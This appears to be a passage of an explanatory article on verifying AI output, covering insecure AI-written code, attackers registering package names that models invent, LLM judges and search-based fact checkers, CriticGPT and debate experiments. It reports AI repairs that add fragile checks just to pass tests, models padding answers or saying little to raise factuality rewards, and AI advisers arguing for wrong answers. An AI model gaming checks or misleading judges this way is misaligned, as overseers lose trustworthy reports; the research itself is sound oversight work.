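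Models seem to avoid familiar flaws more easily, just as Braz and colleagues' reviewers found them more easily. In October 2026, Veracode, another company that sells security tools, had 18 models write code without telling them to consider security. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the models avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of tasks but cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers, in 18%. The average avoidance rate across all four types of flaw rose from 56% in July to 62%. Two types hardly changed and cross-site scripting gained three points, so most of the gain must have come from the fourth, in which attackers insert false entries in a log. Veracode did not publish the number of tasks for each type, so small changes are hard to interpret.

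A coding agent can also reproduce security flaws from the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Vechev (2026) had agents add code to projects that already contained either a safe or an unsafe version of similar code. The unsafe version reduced the share of correct and secure web applications by 3.4% on average, but the average gap reached 35.4% in C and C++ tasks involving memory safety. Telling the agents to be careful about security weakened the effect without removing it.

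When asked about the flaws they had introduced, the agents recognised them in 69.9% of cases. So they often had the knowledge to spot the problem but copied it anyway, much like the developers who needed a reminder. They attributed their choice to code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may be wrong, but the difference between safe and unsafe neighbouring code doesn't depend on them.

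### What it costs to check

Nobody can tell which 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions are safe without checking all of them. Haynes assumes a person spends half an hour on each solution at $100 an hour, so checking them all would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run the model. As models produce more working code, the total cost of review rises.

That estimate also assumes that the reviewers find the flaws. As a rough illustration, suppose they do as well as the participants in Braz and colleagues' second experiment. Without a security instruction, they would catch 12% of the 89 unsafe solutions and accept about 78, so more than half of the accepted code would be unsafe. With the instruction, they would catch 54% and accept 41, so 38% of the accepted code would be unsafe. Many of the SusVibes flaws are probably harder to spot than MD5, so the real figures could well be worse.

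### What automatic tools compare code with

Developers mainly use static analysers, fuzzers and dependency scanners to find security flaws automatically, and each tool relies on a different kind of reference.

A **static analyser** examines code without running it. Doyensec's *Comparing Semgrep Pro and Community* explains that such a tool needs a list of sources, where an attacker's data can enter, and a list of sinks, operations that are dangerous to perform on that data. In the employee lookup, the source is the web request that supplies the ID and the sink is the command that runs the query. The analyser raises an alarm if it can trace a path from source to sink. It may miss the flaw if the project runs its queries through a custom function that isn't on the list of sinks, or if the path crosses more files than the tool can follow. It can also raise a false alarm if it doesn't recognise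 a check that makes the data safe.

A **fuzzer** runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or other signs of failure. It can find inputs that no tester would think of, but someone has to define what counts as a failure. A stray quotation mark in the employee ID breaks the query and produces a database error. In Braz and colleagues' code, an unknown employee produces the same type of error, so a fuzzer could easily treat it as normal. The attack itself returns an ordinary answer with no error.

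A **dependency scanner** checks a project's outside packages and their version numbers against databases of published vulnerabilities. It is very good at spotting an old version with a known flaw. It cannot find a mistake in the project's own code or an unreported flaw in a package. It may also flag a package even when the project never uses the faulty part.

None of these tools would normally flag the negative number in the vacation program. The code performs no dangerous operation, doesn't crash, and may use only safe packages. A reviewer has to know what the number means and who would gain by changing its sign to see the problem. A developer can write a one-line test that the number isn't negative, but has to think of that rule first.

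### When an invented package becomes real

AI models also invent software package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Newer models may do better.

At first an invented package causes little harm. Python and JavaScript have public registries of packages, and a request for a name that isn't there fails. Looking up the name is therefore an excellent check, better than looking up a citation, because the package would have to come from the registry.

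Almost anyone can register an unused package name. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note which packages they invent, and publish malicious software under one of those names. If a model suggests that name again, a developer who follows its advice will install the malicious software. Many invented names are likely to recur. Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, and 43% of those names appeared every time.

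The lookup now succeeds, which is worse than not checking because it falsely reassures the developer. The dependency scanner also won't flag the package until somebody reports it. Invented citations can also pass a check once an index lists them, but a fake package can take over the computer that installs it.

To catch a malicious package published under a name that a model invented, a reviewer has to check who published it, when, and whether established projects use it. Signed build records can help identify the publisher. A package that is several years old is unlikely to have been created to exploit a name that a model invented last month. But new packages are often genuine, so rejecting them all would raise many false alarms.

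### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI systems can also search existing code for flaws that people have missed or misjudged. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. They had severity ratings of 9.2 out of 10, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

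*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. The bugs had been there for more than a decade, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks. So reviewers in 2024 could see the faulty code, but at least part of what they lacked was evidence that it was dangerous, in the form of an input that an attacker could use to break in.

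Maintainers of a large project receive many reports of possible problems and cannot fix them all at once. A working attack shows them that a flaw matters, even if they don't understand how the AI found it.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but attackers still had a chance to use them before the fixes arrived. Details leaked ahead of the planned announcement, and Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Whittaker thinks the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Within days, researchers described another PHP bug that could let attackers run code, and it did not get an emergency fix (Fadilpašić, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, 2026).

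Dependency scanners could not have warned website owners about PHP2Shell in the years before anyone published it, because their databases had no entry for it. An AI auditor doesn't need an entry, because it can examine the code itself. The *Code Review Guide v2* from OWASP, an organisation that publishes free security advice, says attackers have more time than defenders to look for flaws. AI gives defenders many more hours of searching, but attackers can use similar models.

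It is harder to check that a flaw has been fixed than to check that it exists. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious real-world vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs met that standard. Some fixed only part of the problem, and others added a fragile check that was enough to pass the tests but left the underlying cause in place. A reviewer who sees the known attack fail against the repair still has to ask whether a slightly different one would succeed.

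## How much does searching for evidence improve a checker?

Searching can help a checker no more than giving it the right document would. Researchers measure this limit by testing the same checker with and without the document.

In one case, a user asked an AI system the average cost of building a second storey onto a house. The system found three passages on the subject but replied that they did not contain enough information to tell, although one gave a range of $100–300 per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the reply alone to an LLM judge in three separate runs, and the judge found nothing wrong each time. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the reply and cited the range.

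They also compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of flawed items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

### Judges that have no reference

A judge without a document can still rely on its memory, which works well for questions it could answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers and then mark the answers of six language models. LLM judges marked the same answers. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. On the questions GPT-4o could not answer,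 its agreement with the professionals was 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving judges the professionals' reference answers largely solved this problem, and even a small model could judge better with them than GPT-4o did without them.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) explains this pattern with a model in which the judge works out its own answer and checks whether the candidate's answer matches. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, the judge gets it right with probability *c*, and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Then

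chance of agreeing with a right answer = *c*

chance of agreeing with a particular wrong answer = (1 − *c*) ÷ (*k* − 1)

With four options and *c* = 0.7, the judge agrees with a right answer 70% of the time and with a particular wrong one 10% of the time. At *c* = 0.25 both figures are 25%, so the judge's agreement is no evidence that an answer is right. The model applies only when a question has a single right answer and the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence.

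Real judges tend to be lenient when they lack the relevant knowledge, a tendency this model does not include. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. Where human judgements were available, the new verdicts mostly agreed with them.

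One reason may be that most answers look good in isolation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) explains in this way why judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale. Leniency does the most harm when most answers are wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), only about a fifth of the 4,530 answers to quantitative questions about solar-cell materials were right, and neither of the two small judges could reliably tell which without the answer key.

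### How SAFE checks an answer

Outside experiments, a checker has to find the right document itself. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for long factual answers. Suppose an AI system writes two sentences about the Leaning Tower of Pisa: "Construction began in 1173. It has nine storeys, including the bell chamber."

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the text into single claims. Here there are two, the date and the number of storeys.
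2. **Make self-contained.** The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone: "Construction of the Leaning Tower of Pisa began in 1173" and "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, including the bell chamber." A search for "it has nine storeys" would find nothing useful.
3. **Check relevance.** SAFE sets aside claims that have nothing to do with the question. Both of these are relevant.
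4. **Search.** The model writes Google queries for each claim and collects the short extracts that Google displays.
5. **Judge.** The model decides whether the extracts support each claim. They confirm the date, but they give the tower eight storeys, so the second claim fails.

The answer's precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total, or 1 ÷ 2 = 50%.

If the search had found only pages about the tower's tilt, the second claim would still have failed, because SAFE passes a claim only if the search results support it. A true claim that no page mentions also fails, just as a genuine but obscure reference fails a citation lookup.

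Checking claims one at a time also can't reveal a near-copy of existing work, because every claim in the copy may be true. The Semantic Scholar checker therefore searches for similar papers.

### What the tools added

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAFE for a system that compares two responses and picks the better one. The system can also run code and check mathematics. A language model selects the tools by answering set questions about each response, such as whether running code might be useful. The system runs every tool that seems useful and passes the results to a language model, which picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary LLM judge decides. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, the system chooses at random between using the tools and using the ordinary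 judge.

For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers put one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one answer in each pair. For the programming test, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer. With the simple prompt, the judge only picks the better answer, while with the detailed one it also writes its own answer for comparison.

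| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

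Three human annotators also compared the factual answers. When they made a choice, they were right about 77% of the time, but they called a tie in 18% of cases. Breaking the ties at random would have given them a score of about 72%.

The detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78% on the factual answers, nearly as much as the search did. GPT-4o could evidently produce many of the facts but did not use them until the prompt made it write its own answer, much like the developers who needed a reminder to look for security flaws. With only 100 pairs, the further two-point gain from search could easily be due to chance.

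Search added only two points here, but many of the questions concerned things like the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which a large language model has read about many times. Search should matter much more for facts that the judge never learned.

Running code made a bigger difference. Without it, the judges did worse than chance on the programming problems. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which are closely related to it, may have preferred its style. Style doesn't affect how a program behaves when it runs. But running code would expose a security flaw only if the tool tried the relevant attack.

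The mathematics results were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, the system with tools was right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. Adding tools also lowered scores by up to nine points on simple programming problems, where GPT-4-level judges already scored above 97%.

When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search engine and a way to run code, but not the fixed procedure, it did no better than it had without them. They also examined 30 mistakes that the full system made on general chat and safety tasks. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably use tools better.

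### When the search finds the wrong thing

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives an example in which search corrected a small judge model. The judge had high confidence that the flag of Chad is a plain green rectangle, but changed its verdict after search results indicated that this flag was Libya's. In other cases the judge was still wrong after searching. Sometimes a vague question led to off-topic queries. Sometimes the results were relevant but lacked the necessary fact, and sometimes they contained it but the judge still gave the wrong verdict.

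*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that another search doesn't help if the judge already had the decisive passage and misread it, but that no judge can make up for a passage the search failed to return.

More searching can make a checker worse. SAFE sends five Google queries per claim, which often return the same material. In one case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive and misleading extracts led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. SAFE also rejected a true claim because Google's short extracts left out the context that confirmed it. A rival checker that makes a single search and carefully reads the top five results agreed more closely with human annotators.

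A plausible but wrong document can do more harm than several irrelevant ones. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the right source with ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by only two to five percentage points. When they gave the judge a plausible but wrong document, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Precise retrieval also reduces how much the judge has to read. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

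Even official reference answers can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. They also found that, on questions GPT-4o could answer, judges' agreement with experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A checker that can't find a trustworthy source may therefore do better to judge without a reference.

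### When the judge trusts its memory over the evidence

A judge given the right document may still rely on its memory instead. *Judging Against the Reference* measured this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and instructing 13 judges to mark each answer by whether it matched the reference. In one case, the answer and the swapped reference both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

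The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows how often five of the judges graded answers correctly when the researchers swapped in a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
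| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the swapped reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Two of the judges did no better, and Llama did worse.

The researchers tested whether memory was the cause by using a judge's own wrong answers as the references. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference as long as they believed it. Swapping in a famous person's name caused more errors than swapping in an obscure one. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

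The researchers' conclusion that more capable judges are still vulnerable holds for larger models within a family, some of which did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and Qwen3 did much better when it reasoned before answering, so the problem may be fading as reasoning models take over judging.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed wrong references far too readily. The difference may be how confident the judges were in their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues used full worked solutions to hard problems, many of them in finance, where a judge may have had no firm view. The swapped references, by contrast, were bare names and terms that contradicted well-known facts. If confidence explains the difference, a judge is most likely to overrule a document on a subject that its training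 data covered heavily, including facts that have changed since its training.

A checker can also reach the right verdict without using the evidence. One that relies on the evidence should answer "not enough information" when the evidence is removed, but *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that current checkers often keep their original verdict. A high score on well-known claims may therefore be a poor guide to how a checker would handle a claim it has no memory of. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes considering what a checker believes before it sees the evidence, because final accuracy alone does not show this.

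A judge can also make the opposite mistake and give an answer credit for looking like the reference. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 69.2% to 74.0%. They then edited the worse answer in each pair to imitate features of the reference. On these edited pairs, having the reference lowered the judge's accuracy by 1.7 points. A model trained on rewards from such a judge could learn to imitate those features too.

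### Training on rewards from a search

Feedback from a judge without evidence can be worse than no feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model write answers that had to satisfy a list of requirements, then revise them using comments from a judge that had not seen the list. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. It rose to 87% when they just told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it a list of the requirements it had missed. On factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source, revision also made the answers worse.

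The same thing can happen in training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on scores from a judge that rated overall quality without searching. The share of false claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Several teams have therefore built the search into the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for support on Google. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number with support, their full reward is

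*F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. The team needed the extra terms because a model can raise its precision by saying very little, and can raise both precision and detail by reciting true facts about something else. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then listing facts about immigration law.

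The team tried different combinations of these terms on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
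| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward that produced the most accurate and detailed answers also produced the ones GPT-4o rated lowest, because the model padded them with true but irrelevant statements. Adding the relevance term to precision reduced accuracy slightly but made the answers better overall than the original model's. Nearly a third of the trained model's claims were still unsupported.

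Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise. Training on it cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% after training on VeriScore. VeriScore training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the simpler reward left it almost unchanged at 53.9. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses these two rewards as its representative baselines, so they were still standard this year.

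After training, the model made fewer mistakes mainly because it gave fewer claims and answers. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). In PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Per 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 and its right answers from about 20 to 18, and it declined to answer 55. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the model answer anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the answers it was leaving out.

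That tradeoff is good for most users, but it depends on keeping the model close to its starting point. When the researchers loosened that constraint, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

### Claims the search cannot reach

VeriScore gives credit only to supported claims, whereas the simpler reward penalises only contradictions. The difference matters most when the search finds nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the search returns a page that settles a claim, and assume the judge always reads the page correctly.

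| Rule | Chance that a true claim passes | Chance that a false claim passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support required | *q* | 0 |
| Only contradictions penalised | 1 | 1 − *q* |

Under either rule, the probability of passing is exactly *q* higher for a true claim than for a false one. For well-documented facts, *q* is close to 1 and both rules work. When no page covers a claim, *q* is zero, so true and invented claims earn the same reward. Requiring support then trains the model to leave out obscure claims, even true ones, while penalising only contradictions gives it no incentive to stop inventing them.

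An invented paper by a real researcher would probably pass the contradiction test, because people rarely write online that a paper does not exist. The way Chen, Asai and colleagues prepared their data makes such gaps in the evidence more likely. To save time, they collected up to ten web pages per question before training, using an existing answer as the search query, so the pages may not cover a new claim that the model makes up. They also dropped every question for which they found fewer than three pages, so the model had no training on the subjects with the least evidence.

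The caution the model learned may still carry over to such subjects. When the researchers tested the trained model's long answers, they counted a claim as correct only if retrieved text supported it, and the model improved by this stricter standard too. But those tests covered only subjects for which the researchers had documents.

### What a check costs

Meta estimates that the original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes to check one answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel and using 32 high-end graphics processors for the checker alone. Their training used about 4,000 questions with four attempts at each, or about 16,000 answers. Checking those one after another would take about 22 days at the original speed and 22 hours at the new one.

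Most of the work in search-based checking is reading. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured VeriScore at about 33 searches and 335,000 tokens of input, which is consistent with checking one long answer. The paper's own method takes 20 hours to prepare checklists and reward models in advance. Each training step then needs 127 seconds of checking, compared with 1,056 seconds for an older search-based method. The contradiction test of Chen, Asai and colleagues checks two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time, because it compares the whole answer with the retrieved pages at once.

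Human checking costs an estimated $4 per answer, so checking the 16,000 answers in Meta's training run would cost $64,000. Because of the cost, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check even their final results. They used different language models for the training and test versions of VeriScore, but both versions rely on Google searches. If the trained model learned to make false claims that such searches appear to support, those claims would contribute to the reported 23-point gain in precision.

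## Do AI critics and debates help people judge what they do not know?

A critic is a model that describes the problems it finds in an output to help an evaluator. If the critic has reference knowledge the evaluator lacks, it can point out a flaw the evaluator would miss. The evaluator then has to decide whether to believe the criticism.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. In one example, CriticGPT reviewed a function that should open files only in a folder called `/safedir`. The function checks that the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A reviewer who had not thought of this can confirm it by calling the function on a file in `/safedir-private`.

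In another example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that encrypts messages. It warned that the program risked a mix-up with an outdated, insecure library, and that it threw away a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program describes a bug that doesn't exist, but don't say which. A reader who doesn't know the library would have trouble telling.

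### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Training a critic with human ratings runs into the same problem that the critic should solve. Raters may not be able to tell whether a comment on unfamiliar code is right, or notice a serious bug that the critic missed. OpenAI's answer was to have contractors put the bugs in themselves:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
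2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code, and should keep the bug only if the critic misses it at least once in three tries. (OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.)
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the code, already knowing what the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic learns to write critiques that score well.

Contractors agreed much more often about which of two critiques was better when they had the contractor's description of the bug as a reference. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the ratings were inconsistent.

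A critic can catch more bugs simply by complaining about more things. When CriticGPT reviews a piece of code, it therefore produces 28 possible critiques and picks the one with the highest

score = predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most.

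### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

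McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked reference knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

This test included only those of ChatGPT's own bugs that an earlier rater had caught. It therefore leaves out the bugs that every rater missed, where a critic would be most valuable.

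Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and rarely added any. Judges preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. These critiques covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. But they contained more invented bugs than the unaided contractors' critiques, so the contractors failed to remove some of CriticGPT's false claims.

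OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Second raters without a critique did so only 6% of the time. That comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people see flaws, because the contractors with critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some may also have accepted the critique without checking it.

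Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair of solutions to a hard competition problem, without running either one. Comments from an early critic that used CriticGPT's approach made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to each problem, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The researchers suspect that this imbalance left the critic unable to spot the bugs.

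### Critics since 2024

OpenAI now uses an AI critic to review its own code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the critic reviews every change OpenAI's developers propose, and that over 80% of the developers' reactions to it are positive. The critic did much better when it could read the whole project than when it saw only the proposed change. That makes sense if the information needed to spot a flaw, such as a rule about who may read a log, is often in another file.

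Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the critic's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software company's summary of OpenAI's post. That suggests the comments are useful, though developers can also change code because of a mistaken comment. Neither figure measures how many flaws the critic misses. OpenAI chose to keep false alarms low so that developers would keep trusting the critic, even though this meant catching fewer bugs. One of the new risks Trębacz lists is that developers will rely on it too much.

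A critic can help even when it is weaker than the system it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. In one test, this raised the share of problems the stronger model solved on its first attempt from 71.7% to 75.0%. But bad comments can do harm. In another test, where the stronger model had 16 attempts at each problem, it did slightly worse when revising with the worst comments than with no comments.

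### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

A critic works alone, so nobody challenges its false claims. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had only a question about it and two possible answers. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser who had also read the story. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when.

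*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with AI debaters and advisers throughout. The table shows how often the judges in each study picked the right answer.

| Debaters or adviser | Judge | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (2023) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
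| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate made no clear difference with GPT-4 in 2023, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at both lying and debating. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers were much better at lying and fooled the judge 40% of the time. About half of the judges' mistakes with human advisers came when the judge failed to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

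AI systems that argue better should therefore be more dangerous as single advisers and more informative in debates. When Khan and colleagues had the AI systems write several arguments each time and use the most persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Today's models argue much better than GPT-4 Turbo did, so this gap in accuracy may well have widened.

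### Verified quotations

In both studies, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the text exactly. A judge could therefore trust that a marked quotation came from the story without trusting the debater who chose it.

A verified quotation gives the judge a piece of the reference. The debaters have the right document and search it for the judge, who only has to recognise what the passage shows. In the debates between people, the judge saw an average of just 3.5% of the story.

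Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by giving an AI judge only the debaters' arguments, only their quotations, or both. The judge did worst with only the arguments and best with only the quotations. The debaters' own words evidently helped the side that was wrong. AI judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

A genuine quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the next sentence. The opponent can quote the missing sentence in reply, but must first notice that it matters. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' mistakes occurred when the debater with the right answer had failed to make good use of evidence in the story.

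Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI systems as judges. On all nine, judges did better with debate than with an adviser assigned an answer to argue for. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone, but every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On questions with no hidden article, debate helped weaker judges only a little or not at all. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from passing on information the judge lacks.

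People may gain more from the arguments than those AI judges did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found the difference stated in its title. It recorded what each judge believed before the debate, to distinguish judges who changed their minds from those who had been right all along.

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, as RLHF with debate would. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer, concluding that a weaker judge gives more accurate training scores after a debate. It also cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight contest, in which debate did best but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

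### When there is nothing to quote

Khan and colleagues warn that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supports it, and the judge could not tell.

In a debate about a near-copy, the published literature can take the place of the story. Suppose two AI systems debate whether DualDiff is original. One quotes the passage on gating from the Switch Diffusion Transformer paper, and software confirms the quotation. The judge can then compare that short passage with one describing DualDiff. The other debater can point to real differences, but cannot quote a passage that would prove the method new.

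In a debate about whether a cited work is real, the debater who says it is has the advantage because they can settle the matter by producing it. Similarly, a debater who argues that code is unsafe has the advantage because they can supply an input that breaks it.

This assumes that one debater knows the source, as the debaters in the experiments did. Two copies of the same model will usually have the same gaps in knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised almost none of Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers from memory, so two copies of it debating each other would rarely have mentioned the source. If the source is unpublished, as the Copenhagen team's work on the enzyme system was, even a debater who had heard of it would have nothing public to quote.

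### An adviser who is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, because a judge who always believes it does no better than guessing. Real AI systems choose their own answers and are right more often, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose. It answered 88% of the questions about articles correctly, and the judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

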